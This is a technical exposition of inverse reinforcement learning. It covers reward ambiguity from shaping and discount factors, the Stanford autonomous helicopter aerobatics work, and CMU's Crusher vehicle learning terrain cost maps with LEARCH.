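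Error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they reveal only the order of the options. Suppose the route through B has a reward of 10, and a driver can either take the route through C for certain or gamble on an even chance of getting the route through B or nothing. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so C is the better choice if its reward is 6, but the gamble is better if C's reward is 4. Error-free comparisons between the two routes would favor B in both cases, so they can't show which choice is better. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance.

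### Demonstrations from several environments

Shaping hides how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from later rewards. Demonstrations from a second expert with the same rewards but a different discount factor can separate the two. Suppose another driver has the same rewards and randomness but counts the second leg at half its value (γ = 0.5). Under the original rewards, the route through B is worth 5 to this driver and the other route is worth 3, so the driver goes through B 88% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, the route through B is worth −5 and the other is still worth 3, so the driver would hardly ever go through B.

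Let x be how much more reward the first leg gives towards B than towards C, and let y be the same difference for the second leg. The first driver's choices show that x + y = 4, and the second driver's show that x + 0.5y = 2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 4, so the drivers don't dislike the road into B.

Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two experts share a reward function but their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way, their policies determine the reward function up to a constant, which does not affect either expert's choices. The proof assumes that both experts follow the noisy model above, and that the engineer knows their policies, their discount factors and the results of their actions. It also requires more choices than this small map offers, since the drivers have nothing to decide at B or C. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two experts' situations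 are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough.

An engineer may be able to choose what to observe. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who can set the results of every action needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward function as is theoretically possible. If the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

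Nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly. If the engineer wrongly assumes the second driver uses 0.75, the equations give x = −4 and y = 8. This solution fits both drivers perfectly and makes the road into B look unpleasant again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested this problem in a toy domain with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors, some reward function reproduced the experts' policies. About 40% of these functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

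### When the ambiguity matters

This doesn't affect performance while the task stays the same, because the original and shaped rewards lead to the same route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard models of behaviour the ambiguity is harmless if the machine learns and uses the reward function in the same environment. The ambiguity can become harmful if the discount factor or the results of actions change.

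Suppose an engineer plans with the shaped rewards and a discount factor of 0.8. The route through B now scores −20 + 0.8 × 30 = 4, and the route through C scores 4.8, so the planner chooses C. Under the original rewards, the route through B would still score higher, 8 to 4.8. With Φ(B) = −400, a discount factor of 0.99 is enough to change the route. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so any change in the discount factor, however small, can change the route. Skalse and Abate prove that if actions affect what happens next, then after any such change some of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations are as far apart as two reward functions can be.

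Changes to the road can cause similar errors. Suppose the learned function attaches the −20 to turning left at A, which has always led to B. Roadworks then divert the left turn to D, where the rest of the trip has a reward of 8. The driver would turn left, because 8 is more than 6. The planner scores the left turn at −12 and goes through C. Attaching the −20 to arrival at B doesn't solve the problem, because the demonstrations include no drive from A to D and the program could give it any score. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different results in the new environment, the old data do not constrain its average reward at all. They point out that engineers face this situation whenever they learn a reward function in a simulator that differs slightly from the real world.

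These theorems concern the worst reward function that fits the data, and a particular program may find a much better one. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the search to simple functions could help if the true reward function is likely to be simple. Building the reward function from named features also narrows the choice. For example, a weighted sum of minutes and gravel cannot subtract 20 points at the entrance to one junction and add them back at the exit.

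But features that always change together cause the same problem. Suppose every route in the three-route example uses 0.1 litres of fuel per minute. The recordings then determine only the weight on minutes plus a tenth of the weight on fuel. Any two weights that give the same total predict the same trips. If the driver buys an electric car, however, a planner that puts all the weight on fuel will choose differently from one that puts it all on time.

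Some changes of task are harmless. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, for example, the destination changes from one request to the next. Without discounting, shaping adds the same amount to every route between a given start and destination, so it can't change which route scores highest. It can still make the scores of individual road segments misleading, for example by adding a penalty to the segment that enters a junction and an equal bonus to the segment that leaves it.

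### Errors in the assumed model of the expert

Every inference so far assumes something about how the expert's choices relate to the reward function. Most programs assume that people discount future rewards by a constant factor and are indifferent to risk. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research that contradicts both assumptions, and work out which errors each standard model can tolerate.

A program that assumes the expert always acts optimally tolerates no errors. The two standard noisy models tolerate a wrong guess about how random the expert is, because it only rescales the learned rewards. The noisy model that Ramachandran and Amir used can tolerate more if the engineer needs only the best policy. In that case, it works for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. None of the models tolerates even a slight error in the discount factor or in the assumed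 results of actions. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily. An engineer who reads learned weights therefore needs to know which discount factor and simulator the program used.

These are worst-case results too. Skalse and Abate report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), a wrong model of the human also led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

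A program could try to learn a person's mistakes and aims at the same time. But a driver who goes through B may be choosing the best route under one reward function, or the worst route under the same function with every sign reversed, and the recordings fit both explanations equally well. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that learning both from a single stream of behaviour always allows several such degenerate solutions, even when the program prefers simple explanations. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the two in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties. An engineer therefore needs some outside knowledge of how people make mistakes.

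### Comparing and simplifying learned rewards

Training the same program twice may produce two reward functions whose values look unrelated. Engineers can check whether the difference matters by removing the effects of shaping and scale before comparing the functions. Skalse and Abate describe three ways to measure the distance between reward functions. Gleave and colleagues (2021) introduced EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores how the environment responds to actions. They also proved a limit on the *regret*, the reward lost by optimising one function when the other is correct. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) accounted for the environment's responses in DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), but did not prove such a limit. Skalse and Abate's own STARC family of measures gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret.

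One version of STARC first replaces each reward function with the equivalent one whose squared scores have the smallest sum. The table applies this step to the map with B and C. The raw distance is the square root of the summed squared differences from the original scores.

| Reward function | A to B, B to end | A to C, C to end | Raw distance from original | Scores after removing shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
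| Original | 0, 10 | 0, 6 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Shaped | −20, 30 | 0, 6 | 28.3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Payoffs of B and C swapped | 0, 6 | 0, 10 | 5.7 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

By raw distance, the shaped function is far from the original, and the function that prefers the wrong route is fairly close to it. STARC first removes the shaping, which makes the shaped function identical to the original and the wrong-route function its exact opposite. It then rescales each function to the same length and measures its distance from the original, which is 0 for the shaped function and 1, the maximum, for the wrong-route function.

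Nobody has a real expert's reward function, so engineers cannot measure how far a learned one is from it, but they can measure the distances between reward functions from several training runs. Large distances show that the data or the training have left something important undetermined. The spread of a Bayesian posterior serves a similar purpose, and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure ambiguity in objectives inferred from language models. STARC distances apply to one environment and one discount factor, so engineers who plan to use a reward function elsewhere need to recalculate them for the new conditions.

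Skalse and Abate advise careful evaluation of learned reward functions. As examples, they cite Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), who examined learned rewards directly, and Jenner and Gleave (2022), who simplified a reward function before displaying it. Shaping makes this simplification possible because an engineer can look for the equivalent function that is easiest to read. On the map with B and C, one of the simplest gives 4 for the drive from B to the destination and zero for everything else. This removes the misleading −20 and correctly shows that the route through B is better by 4. But three other displays are just as simple: 4 for the drive from A to B, −4 for the drive from A to C, or −4 for the drive from C to the destination. All four lead to the same route, and we cannot tell from the first driver's trips which stretch of road the driver likes or dislikes.

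## Helicopters: adjusting reward weights by comparing flights with the pilot's

The Stanford engineers needed an objective that made a helicopter fly as well as their pilot without crashing. This did not require the pilot's true reward function, which they could not have recovered from recordings alone. In 2006 they set the weights of a reward function largely by hand, comparing the helicopter's flights with the pilot's to decide which weights to change. From 2007 they inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, and after that the exact weights mattered much less.

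### Setting 24 weights by hand

In the 2006 work, the engineers wrote a target trajectory for each manoeuvre, and the weights determined how much each of the 24 penalties in their reward function counted relative to the others. For example, a heavy penalty on position error makes the helicopter return to its position quickly, but this may require violent control movements.

To find the weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm. The weights from the intermediate rounds were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter". They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that intermediate weights can have the wrong sign. If the pilot's flight contains more of some error than the current policy's flight, the next set of weights can reward that error. A policy that seeks out the error does no damage in simulation but may crash a real helicopter.

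The engineers therefore adjusted the weights by hand instead of using the formula. They looked for the features that differed most between the helicopter's flight and the pilot's, raised or lowered the weights on those features, computed a new controller and compared the flights again. A person can choose changes of a sensible size and knows not to reward errors. Abbeel and colleagues say their procedure follows the philosophy of inverse reinforcement learning but not its strict formulation, and report that it still converged in a few rounds.

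The 2004 guarantee applies to any policy that matches the expert's average feature totals, no matter how an engineer found it. But the proof that the search ends does not apply when a person chooses the reward weights, and Abbeel and colleagues do not report how closely the 24 totals matched in the end.

### Correcting the flip

The 2006 paper describes one correction in detail, to the flip controller that worked in the simulator but oscillated on the real helicopter. The fault could have been in the weights, the simulator or the sensors, or the helicopter might have been unable to flip smoothly. The pilot's flips had no oscillation, which ruled out the last possibility. One of the 24 features, the change in the control inputs, directly measured the difference between the pilot's flips and the controller's, so the engineers knew which penalty to raise.

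Squaring the changes makes this feature sensitive to oscillation. If a control has to move by one full unit, a single jump gives a penalty of 1² = 1 before weighting, while ten steps of 0.1 give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The 2006 controller sent commands ten times a second, so spreading the movement over one second would cut the penalty by 90%.

The engineers had added this feature because their early controllers switched rapidly between low and high values. The feature worked well for steady circling. To stop it from interfering with flips and rolls, they designed the controller in two phases. In the first, they computed the best sequence of control inputs for a flip with no wind or noise. In the second, they penalised only changes in how far the inputs departed from that sequence. The controller could then reverse the rotor blades quickly at the planned moment without a penalty, while rapid unplanned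 corrections were still penalised.

The larger penalty fixed the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the old weight misrepresented the pilot's preferences. In simulator tests, the delay from filtering the sensor readings and the noise in the estimated state harmed performance more than random disturbances to the helicopter did. A controller that changes its inputs less often tolerates delay better, so the new weight may partly have compensated for an error in the simulator rather than reflected the pilot's taste for smooth flying. However, the engineers used the same weights for the sideways roll, which suggests that they hadn't tuned them to just one manoeuvre.

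### Funnels and accumulated errors

In a tail-in funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail pointing at the centre, tilted so that its rotor also pushes it inwards. In the 2006 funnel, the helicopter flew at 5.3 metres a second around a circle with a radius of 5 metres, which requires a tilt of about 30 degrees. Over twelve circuits, its root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most.

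The engineers used the pilot's flights to judge the trade-offs between features, but they defined the target circle themselves, so the controller could follow it more closely than the pilot could. A controller that reproduced the pilot's average errors would have flown less accurately.

The funnels also depended on a feature that adds up past errors. In a steady wind, a controller that reacts only to the current error can settle slightly off target, where its correction balances the wind. A running total keeps growing while the error lasts, so the controller pushes harder until the error shrinks. The team's running total discounted old errors by 1% at each time step.

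When the engineers left out the running total of heading error, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed completely. The controllers relied on a simplified model of the helicopter that was accurate only near the expected orientation, so a large heading error produced unsuitable commands that increased the error. The running total of orientation error seemed to matter less for flips and rolls.

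Penalising accumulated position error, by contrast, brought no benefit, and controllers with a larger penalty on it were often unstable. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues suggested that this could be because a helicopter can correct its position directly only along the line of its rotor's thrust, which moves as the helicopter tilts. The team had to test the penalty to discover that it didn't help, because an engineer who saw "accumulated position error" in the list of features would easily understand it and might well expect penalising it to work.

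### Inferring the pilot's intended path

Better weights could not solve every problem, because the engineers still had to write the targets by hand. Hand-written targets had produced only novice-level flips and rolls, and no tic-toc.

In 2007 the Stanford group began taking targets from recorded flights. Its project page lists videos of flips and rolls learned from a single demonstration in June, and of flips and a tic-toc learned from several in September. Coates and colleagues pointed out at the time that a controller that follows one recorded flight can at best repeat it, including the pilot's mistakes. With several flights, a program can separate the mistakes from what the pilot intended.

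The engineers chose which of their pilot Garett Oku's flights were good enough to give to the program, so their judgement influenced the objective before any calculation began.

Averaging the chosen flights moment by moment would not work. If the pilot starts one flip half a second earlier than another, the helicopter may be upright in one recording while it is upside down in the other, and the average matches neither flight. Even when the timing matches, the average path may be physically impossible.

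Coates and colleagues instead treated the intended path as hidden, and each recording as an imperfect measurement of it. In simplified form, their model is:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + noise

next intended state = prediction of a rough dynamics model + correction + noise

A *dynamics model* predicts how the helicopter will move given its current state and control inputs. The program has to work out the intended path, the matching moments, the drift and the corrections together.

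The program allows for differences in timing when it matches moments in the recordings to the hidden path. The hidden path has twice as many time steps as the average recording, and each step in a recording moves one, two or three steps along it. The program can advance three steps at a time where the pilot flies quickly and one where the pilot flies slowly.

Even an expert pilot finds it hard to stay over one spot during repeated flips. The resulting errors last for many time steps, so random noise describes them poorly. The program models this gradual drift by giving each recording its own slowly changing position offset. If the helicopter slides five metres north over a series of flips in one recording, the program can attribute the slide to that flight and keep it out of the intended path.

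The corrections deal with errors in the rough dynamics model. If the helicopter's acceleration differs from the prediction at the same point in every recording, the model is probably wrong at that point. The program adds a correction that changes slowly along the path, so that the inferred path is consistent with the helicopter's observed dynamics.

The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Start with an evenly spaced alignment of the recordings and default noise levels.
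2. Estimate the intended path using a Kalman smoother, a standard method for reconstructing a changing state from noisy measurements.
3. Update the noise levels to fit that estimate.
4. Realign each recording with the estimated path, using a method from speech recognition called dynamic time warping.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop changing.

Coates and colleagues had no proof that this loop finds the best overall answer, but it worked well in their experiments. They also had to rule out a useless answer, much as inverse reinforcement learning has to rule out a reward of zero everywhere. If the program chose the path and the noise levels together, it could pick a path that followed the rough dynamics model exactly and set that model's noise to zero. This path would count as an infinitely good fit, whatever the pilot had done. The program therefore fits the noise levels while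 averaging over possible paths, and picks the most likely path only at the end.

### Entering the pilot's advice as a measurement

Pilots can describe some features of a good manoeuvre that their own flights don't quite show. For example, they would tell a novice that a flip should stay in the same place. Coates and colleagues entered this advice as one more noisy measurement of the intended path, as if an instrument had measured the helicopter's intended position as zero. The noise level expresses how much to trust the advice. For a flip, the noise level is never zero, because no helicopter can flip without changing position at least slightly.

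An invented example shows how the noise level works. Suppose that at one moment of a flip, five recordings place the helicopter 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 metres north of its starting point, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Ignoring drift and physics, the best estimate of the intended position is the average, 2.4 metres. Advice of 0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres moves the estimate to about 0.6 metres. If the advice instead has a standard deviation of 2 metres, it counts the same as one extra recording, and the estimate is 2.0 metres.

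The team gave the same advice for rolls and tic-tocs. For the airshow, they added that vertical loops, stall-turns and a half-roll followed by a half-loop should lie in a single vertical plane. A "hurricane", a fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal plane, and a "knife-edge" in a vertical one.

The advice is easy to inspect and change because each piece is a short equation with a tolerance in metres. An engineer can remove a piece and rerun the program to see how much of the result came from it rather than from the flights. But the advice is still a hand-written part of a learned objective, and a wrong piece with a small tolerance would override good demonstrations.

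### What the team could check on a plot

The inferred path is a list of positions, orientations, speeds and control inputs over time, so the engineers could draw it next to the flights it came from. Coates and colleagues compared the airshow's two loops from the side and found that the inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's. Nobody had told the program that loops should be round, so this was good evidence that it had removed some of the pilot's errors. Seen from above, the path lay in one vertical plane. This was weaker evidence, because the engineers had given the program that advice, but it confirmed that the program could follow the advice without violating physics.

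Another plot compared the rough dynamics model's errors in vertical acceleration before and after the program aligned the recordings. For the first 40 seconds of the airshow, the errors were roughly one to two times the acceleration of gravity. This was hard to make out before alignment, but afterward the plot showed exactly where along the path the errors occurred and how large they were. Such a plot also helps check the alignment, because errors from separate flights would be unlikely to line up if the program had matched the wrong moments.

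In videos from Coates and colleagues, the team's software displays the real helicopter in black and the target in white during autonomous flights. A display like this helps to locate a fault. If the black helicopter stays with the white one and the manoeuvre still looks wrong, the target is probably wrong. If the black one strays, the cause is more likely the controller, the dynamics model or the wind.

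The engineers had less success reading what the controller had computed from the objective, even though the objective's features were named and its target could be plotted. For each moment of a flight, the controller used a table of numbers that gave the expected future penalty for being off target in any combination of ways. Six of the 17 possible combinations of errors usually accounted for 97% of the total, but when Abbeel and colleagues inspected the most important ones, they found none that were consistently dominant.

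Simulation also became less useful as a check. By 2010 the simulator used a separate dynamics model for each part of the path, fitted to the same demonstrations that had produced the target. The controller performed nearly perfectly in that simulator, but an engineer could learn little about the real flight from this, because the target and the simulator shared any errors that came from the recordings.

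### A better objective or a better dynamics model

The 2008 and 2010 papers report large improvements, but only some of them are evidence that the learned objective was better, because the dynamics model and the controller also changed.

| Result | Objective | Dynamics model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airshow error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m | Same | Refitted with data from autonomous flights | Same design |
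| Spread in position during rolls fell from 4.6 m to 2.3 m | Learned target replaced a hand-written one | Local models replaced a single model | Recomputed during flight |
| Tic-toc succeeded after repeated failures | Learned target replaced a hand-written one | Local models replaced a single model | Recomputed during flight |
| Total cost of the second airshow rose when the controller looked less far ahead | Same | Same | Looked ahead 2, 1 or 0 seconds |

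The airshow result is the easiest to interpret. On its first autonomous attempt, the helicopter had a root-mean-square position error of 3.29 metres. The engineers added the new flight data to the dynamics model, computed a new controller, and reduced the error to 1.75 metres. They kept the same inferred target because inferring it again took several minutes, while updating the model and controller took seconds and allowed several test flights on one tank of fuel. The 47% reduction therefore came from a better model of how the helicopter moves. The error measures distance from the inferred target, so it can't show whether that target matched what the pilot wanted.

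The dynamics model was persistently inaccurate. In some manoeuvres, the rough model's error in vertical acceleration reached three times the acceleration of gravity. Abbeel and colleagues attributed this mainly to factors missing from their description of the helicopter, such as the airflow around it and the bending of the blades. Punjani and Abbeel, in *Deep Learning Helicopter Dynamics Models*, later used the Stanford flight data to train a neural network that predicts acceleration from half a second of flight. The network improves predictions of the helicopter's motion but does not address what the reward should be.

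The tic-toc is the best evidence for the learned objective. The hand-written targets failed repeatedly, and Coates and colleagues blamed the complicated relationship between tilt, sideways motion, height and thrust, which made it extremely hard to write a path the helicopter could fly. The learned target succeeded on the first attempt, but that flight also used local dynamics models, and the team did not report trying the learned target with the old model. The two improvements are also hard to separate because both came from the same aligned recordings. One of the September 2007 videos on Stanford's project page is titled "Tic-toc from multiple demonstrations and online learning", which suggests that the team was improving the dynamics model between flights at that stage too.

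In rolls, the helicopter held its position about twice as well as in 2006 and used less thrust. Abbeel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new target and the new dynamics models together. The controller had also changed, from one that computed its control rules before take-off to one that recalculated them 20 times a second for the next two seconds of flight.

To isolate the effect of lookahead, the team flew the second airshow repeatedly on a calm day with the controller's lookahead set to two seconds, one second or zero. The helicopter completed the airshow every time, but the total cost was significantly higher with less lookahead. On windier days, the recalculating controller completed manoeuvres that were otherwise impossible. In one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back.

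### Why many weights then worked

Many reward weights worked with a learned target. Abbeel and colleagues thought this was probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred path, which was often not true of targets they had written by hand.

When the helicopter cannot fly a target exactly, the weights determine which part of the target to give up. Suppose every flight must miss the target by a total of 4 metres, divided between height and sideways position. With equal weights on the two squared errors, the best flight is 2 metres off in each. If the weight on height is three times as large, the best flight is 1 metre off in height and 3 metres off sideways. If the helicopter can fly the target exactly, both errors are zero whatever the weights. In real flights, though, wind and modelling errors push the helicopter off the path, so extreme weights can still cause trouble.

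This made the engineers' work easier, but it also made the weights less informative, because one can infer little about the pilot's priorities from any one set of weights when many sets produce good flights. Someone inspecting the later objective would learn more from the target path.

Accounts differ on whether the reward weights came from the engineers or the pilot. In the 2010 paper, the engineers "choose a reward function" that penalises departures from the inferred path. The team's own 2009 overview, *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, instead says that the demonstrations allowed them to learn appropriate reward parameters as well as target trajectories. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary published with it, describes the task as inverse reinforcement learning and adds that the pilot's behaviour and its variability implicitly contain the penalties. Both descriptions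 are reasonable for the target path, but the 2010 procedure has no step that infers the penalties from the pilot.

Newspapers and press officers simplified further. According to *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, the helicopters learned difficult stunts by watching other helicopters perform them. The Register objected in *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware* (2008) that, more accurately, a human pilot had programmed an autopilot by flying a helicopter fitted with sensors. This description is closer to the papers, but it leaves out the engineers, who chose the flights, wrote the advice and set the penalties.

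### Changing the target when the pilot's flight was unsuitable

Because the target was explicit, the engineers could also change it when copying the pilot would have been a mistake. They did this for autorotation, an emergency landing without engine power. The pilot lets the helicopter descend so that the airflow keeps the rotor spinning, tilts it back near the ground to slow down, and then uses the rotor's remaining energy to land gently.

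Abbeel and colleagues slowed the pilot's best demonstration of the slowing-down phase so that it ended with no forward speed. The pilot preferred to come in fast because a person can judge the helicopter's height well and time the final tilt precisely. The computer measured height less accurately than the pilot but rotor speed more accurately, so it could keep the rotor at the right speed throughout the descent and needed less forward speed in reserve. The safest path for the computer was therefore different from the pilot's. The helicopter touched down gently in all 25 test landings with the modified target.

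The engineers made a larger change for "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its own vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees a second. The pilot demonstrated ordinary flips on the spot. The engineers removed the spin from the target, the dynamics model and the cost function, so that the controller tracked only the rotor's tilt and the helicopter's position. They then set a spin of 320 degrees a second. With this target, which combined the pilot's flips with the engineers' spin, the helicopter performed a manoeuvre that nobody had demonstrated to it.

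### Conditions that made the corrections possible

With 24 features, an engineer can compare two flights one feature at a time and roughly predict what changing each weight will do. Each feature also refers to something physical, so the engineer can see the difference between the pilot's flight and the computer's in the air as well as in the numbers. The oscillating flip was easy to correct because one feature measured the fault almost directly. If the reward function had not already penalized changes in the inputs, the engineers would have had to add that penalty first, as they had done earlier when the controls switched back and forth.

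Researchers could test each change by having the helicopter repeat the same flip or airshow. An improvement was then unlikely to come from an easier task, although the weather still varied. The computer also flew each path very consistently, so every flight produced more data from the region where the dynamics model had to be accurate. Such comparisons are much harder for driving in traffic, where the same situation never occurs twice.

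The team relied on the pilot, Oku, to judge the results, and Oku agreed that the computer flew the manoeuvres better than the demonstrations. Oku had also flown those demonstrations, so this was not an independent assessment of whether the objective was right. But pilots know what they are trying to fly, even when they can't fly it as accurately as the computer, so Oku was well placed to notice if the program was aiming for a different flight. The measurements of position and thrust also supported Oku's judgement.

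The team could also tolerate failed tests, because the helicopters weighed about five kilograms and a safety pilot stood by with the transmitter. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the safety pilot held down a switch, so letting go returned control to a person at once. The team avoided learning methods that deliberately try unfamiliar actions, because these would have led to crashes. Every controller they tested was designed to fly as well as possible according to the current model, and in the 2006 work they never needed more than three rounds of flying and refitting that model.

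Even so, Abbeel and colleagues offered no formal guarantee that their controllers would still work if the helicopter's weight, its engine or the air conditions changed. They based their confidence on many successful flights and extensive simulation, and noted that there is no better guarantee for human pilots flying the same manoeuvres.

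## Off-road and urban driving: viewing the learned objective as a cost map

The helicopter engineers could change a weight, fly the same manoeuvre again and compare the two flights. An off-road vehicle keeps meeting ground that nobody has driven on, so its engineers also need to know how the objective scores terrain outside their recordings. They can find out by drawing a cost map of the area. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) give the most detailed account of this in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*. They worked on Crusher, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle that could cross steep slopes, ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation.

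### Why hand-tuned costs hid the cause of a failure

Crusher's perception software turned camera images and laser measurements into features of each patch of ground, such as the height of the tallest object and the density of whatever stood at wheel level. The cost function had to represent how undesirable each patch was, not just whether it was passable, because Crusher could drive through a lot of terrain that it was better to avoid. For example, the function had to determine how far the vehicle should push through dense vegetation to get around a small ditch.

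For more than three years, engineers tuned the cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors by hand. Their version-control records show 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 changes to its parameters, not counting those they tried and dropped. Silver and colleagues estimate that the work took hundreds of hours. The engineers had to retune the cost function whenever the perception software changed.

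Suppose Crusher hits a log hidden in a bush. Perception may have missed the log, the cost function may have assigned too low a cost to solid objects, or the planner may have been unable to turn sharply enough. An engineer can check whether the log appears in the features. But nobody knows the correct cost for the log, and people stop tuning when they run out of patience, so a better setting of the same cost function might have avoided the collision. Silver and colleagues call this a problem of blame assignment. Raising the cost of solid objects might prevent the collision even if the planner was at fault, but make the vehicle too cautious elsewhere.

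Demonstrations give engineers a standard to check against. If a thorough search finds no cost function that makes the planner take the expert's route, the engineer has reason to suspect the features, the planner or the demonstration itself.

### One round of LEARCH

A program called LEARCH ("learning to search"), the more flexible successor to maximum margin planning, did the searching. In outline, each round of training goes as follows.

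1. Compute the cost of every cell on the training maps from its features. In the first round, every cell costs 1.
2. Temporarily lower the cost of cells away from the expert's path, and plan the cheapest route between the expert's start and destination.
3. Count how often the planned route and the expert's path cross each kind of terrain. Mark terrain that the plan crosses more often with +1, to raise its cost, and terrain that the expert crosses more often with −1. Larger differences count for more.
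4. Fit a regressor, a function that predicts these marks from the features.
5. Multiply the cost of each cell by e raised to a small multiple of the regressor's prediction, and start again.

The regressor spreads each correction to other ground with similar features. Without it, the program would change costs only for the exact combinations of features it had encountered. Multiplying costs by the corrections, rather than adding them, keeps every cost above zero, which planners such as A* require.

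In an invented example, the direct route crosses 10 cells of brush, and the expert goes round on 14 cells of trail. With a step size of 0.1, the costs change like this:

| Rounds completed | Brush, per cell | Trail, per cell | Direct route | Expert's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 13.5 | 10.4 |

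After two rounds, the expert's route already has a lower cost than the direct route. But if step 2 subtracts 0.2 from the cost of each brush cell, the direct route still has the lower cost during training, at 10.2, so the program runs a third round.

LEARCH raises costs only where its planner's path goes and the expert's does not. Some earlier systems instead treated any ground beside the driven path as bad, although the driver might have been happy to use it. LEARCH lowers costs along the expert's path only until that path has the lowest total cost, so a ditch can keep a high cost if the expert crossed it only because every alternative was worse.

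### Watching the plan approach the expert's path

Silver and colleagues published a series of cost maps for a satellite image covering about 300 by 250 metres. Brighter cells have higher costs, a red line marks the expert's path and a green line marks the current plan. As training continues, contrasts appear in the map and the green line follows more of the red one. Where the lines diverge, an engineer can examine the terrain under each. If the plan cuts through woods that are as dark on the map as the neighbouring grass, either training has not finished or the features don't distinguish trees from grass.

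A flexible enough function could reproduce a training path by memorising it. The team therefore also planned routes between three new pairs of points, on terrain the program had never seen, and got similar behaviour. In larger tests, they measured how far the plans strayed from separate sets of expert paths. They also divided the cost of each expert path by the cost of the plan. A ratio near 1 means the expert's path has almost the lowest cost available.

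When simple regressors stopped reducing the error, LEARCH could fit a more complicated function and add its output to the list of features. From a greyscale satellite image, it produced a new image that separated kinds of terrain without using any terrain labels. The team could display these learned features too, but nobody had chosen what they represented, so an engineer had to guess from the image what each one responded to. Adding a few of them improved Crusher's onboard cost function, but adding too many made it worse on new drives.

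### Errors in the experts' paths

People often take a slightly longer path than they need to. Suppose an expert crosses a uniform meadow on a curve of 14 cells when the straight line takes 10. No positive cost for grass gives the curve a lower total cost than the line, so the expert's path is *unachievable*. LEARCH still lowers the cost of grass in every round, because the expert's path crosses four more cells of grass than the planned one.

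Silver and colleagues demonstrated the damage on a small map with three example paths. The unachievable path lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner no longer reproduced one of the others. They fixed this by balancing the two kinds of correction, so that all the marks to raise costs together count as much as all the marks to lower them. In the meadow example, the corrections become 10/10 − 14/14 = 0, so the cost of grass does not change. They then displayed the cell-by-cell ratio of the cost maps with and without balancing, which showed that grass cost about 12% more with it.

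Balanced and unbalanced training performed about equally well when the team generated paths from a known cost function, but balanced training did much better when people drew the paths. The trouble therefore came from the way people draw paths, and tests using only simulated experts would have missed it.

Smaller errors in the example paths also distorted the maps. On another illustrative map, two of the paths ran slightly too close to some trees. LEARCH therefore gave trees a low cost, and the planner failed to reproduce an expert's path around them. The correction treats the expert's path as the middle of a corridor. In each round, the program finds the lowest-cost path within the corridor and learns from that path instead. This change tripled the average cost of the trees.

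The corridor's width depends on a judgement about what the expert meant. Narrow corridors improved performance on separate test paths, while wide ones smoothed away useful information. If a driver had stayed near the trees to keep out of sight, the corridor could erase that preference. Silver and colleagues could choose the width by testing on other paths, but this works only if those paths reflect the preferences that matter.

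### Differences between what the driver and the robot knew

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, extended the method from fixed maps to onboard sensors, whose view changes as the vehicle moves. Crusher's detailed perception reached 20 metres and a coarser version reached 60, while its waypoints could be hundreds of metres apart. A driver may turn onto a track because it leads to a bridge beyond sensor range. If LEARCH fits that turn using only the ground in view, it may wrongly assign too high a cost to the grass on the other side.

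To avoid this, the 2010 version of the program replans the unseen part of the expert's route using the costs the robot would have assumed there, and learns only from cells the robot observed. This greatly reduces the influence of the expert's private knowledge on the cost of visible ground.

Drivers' recorded actions may also differ from what they intended at the time. In one example, a driver heads straight on, discovers a dead end and turns away. From any point before the discovery, the rest of the recorded path looks like a strange, planned detour across open ground. To find such moments, Silver and colleagues fitted each drive with a more flexible cost function than they meant to use in the end, then removed any moment that still fitted far worse than the rest of the drive. In a test on one drive, removing about 10% of the moments improved the fit to the remainder and slightly improved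 performance on other drives.

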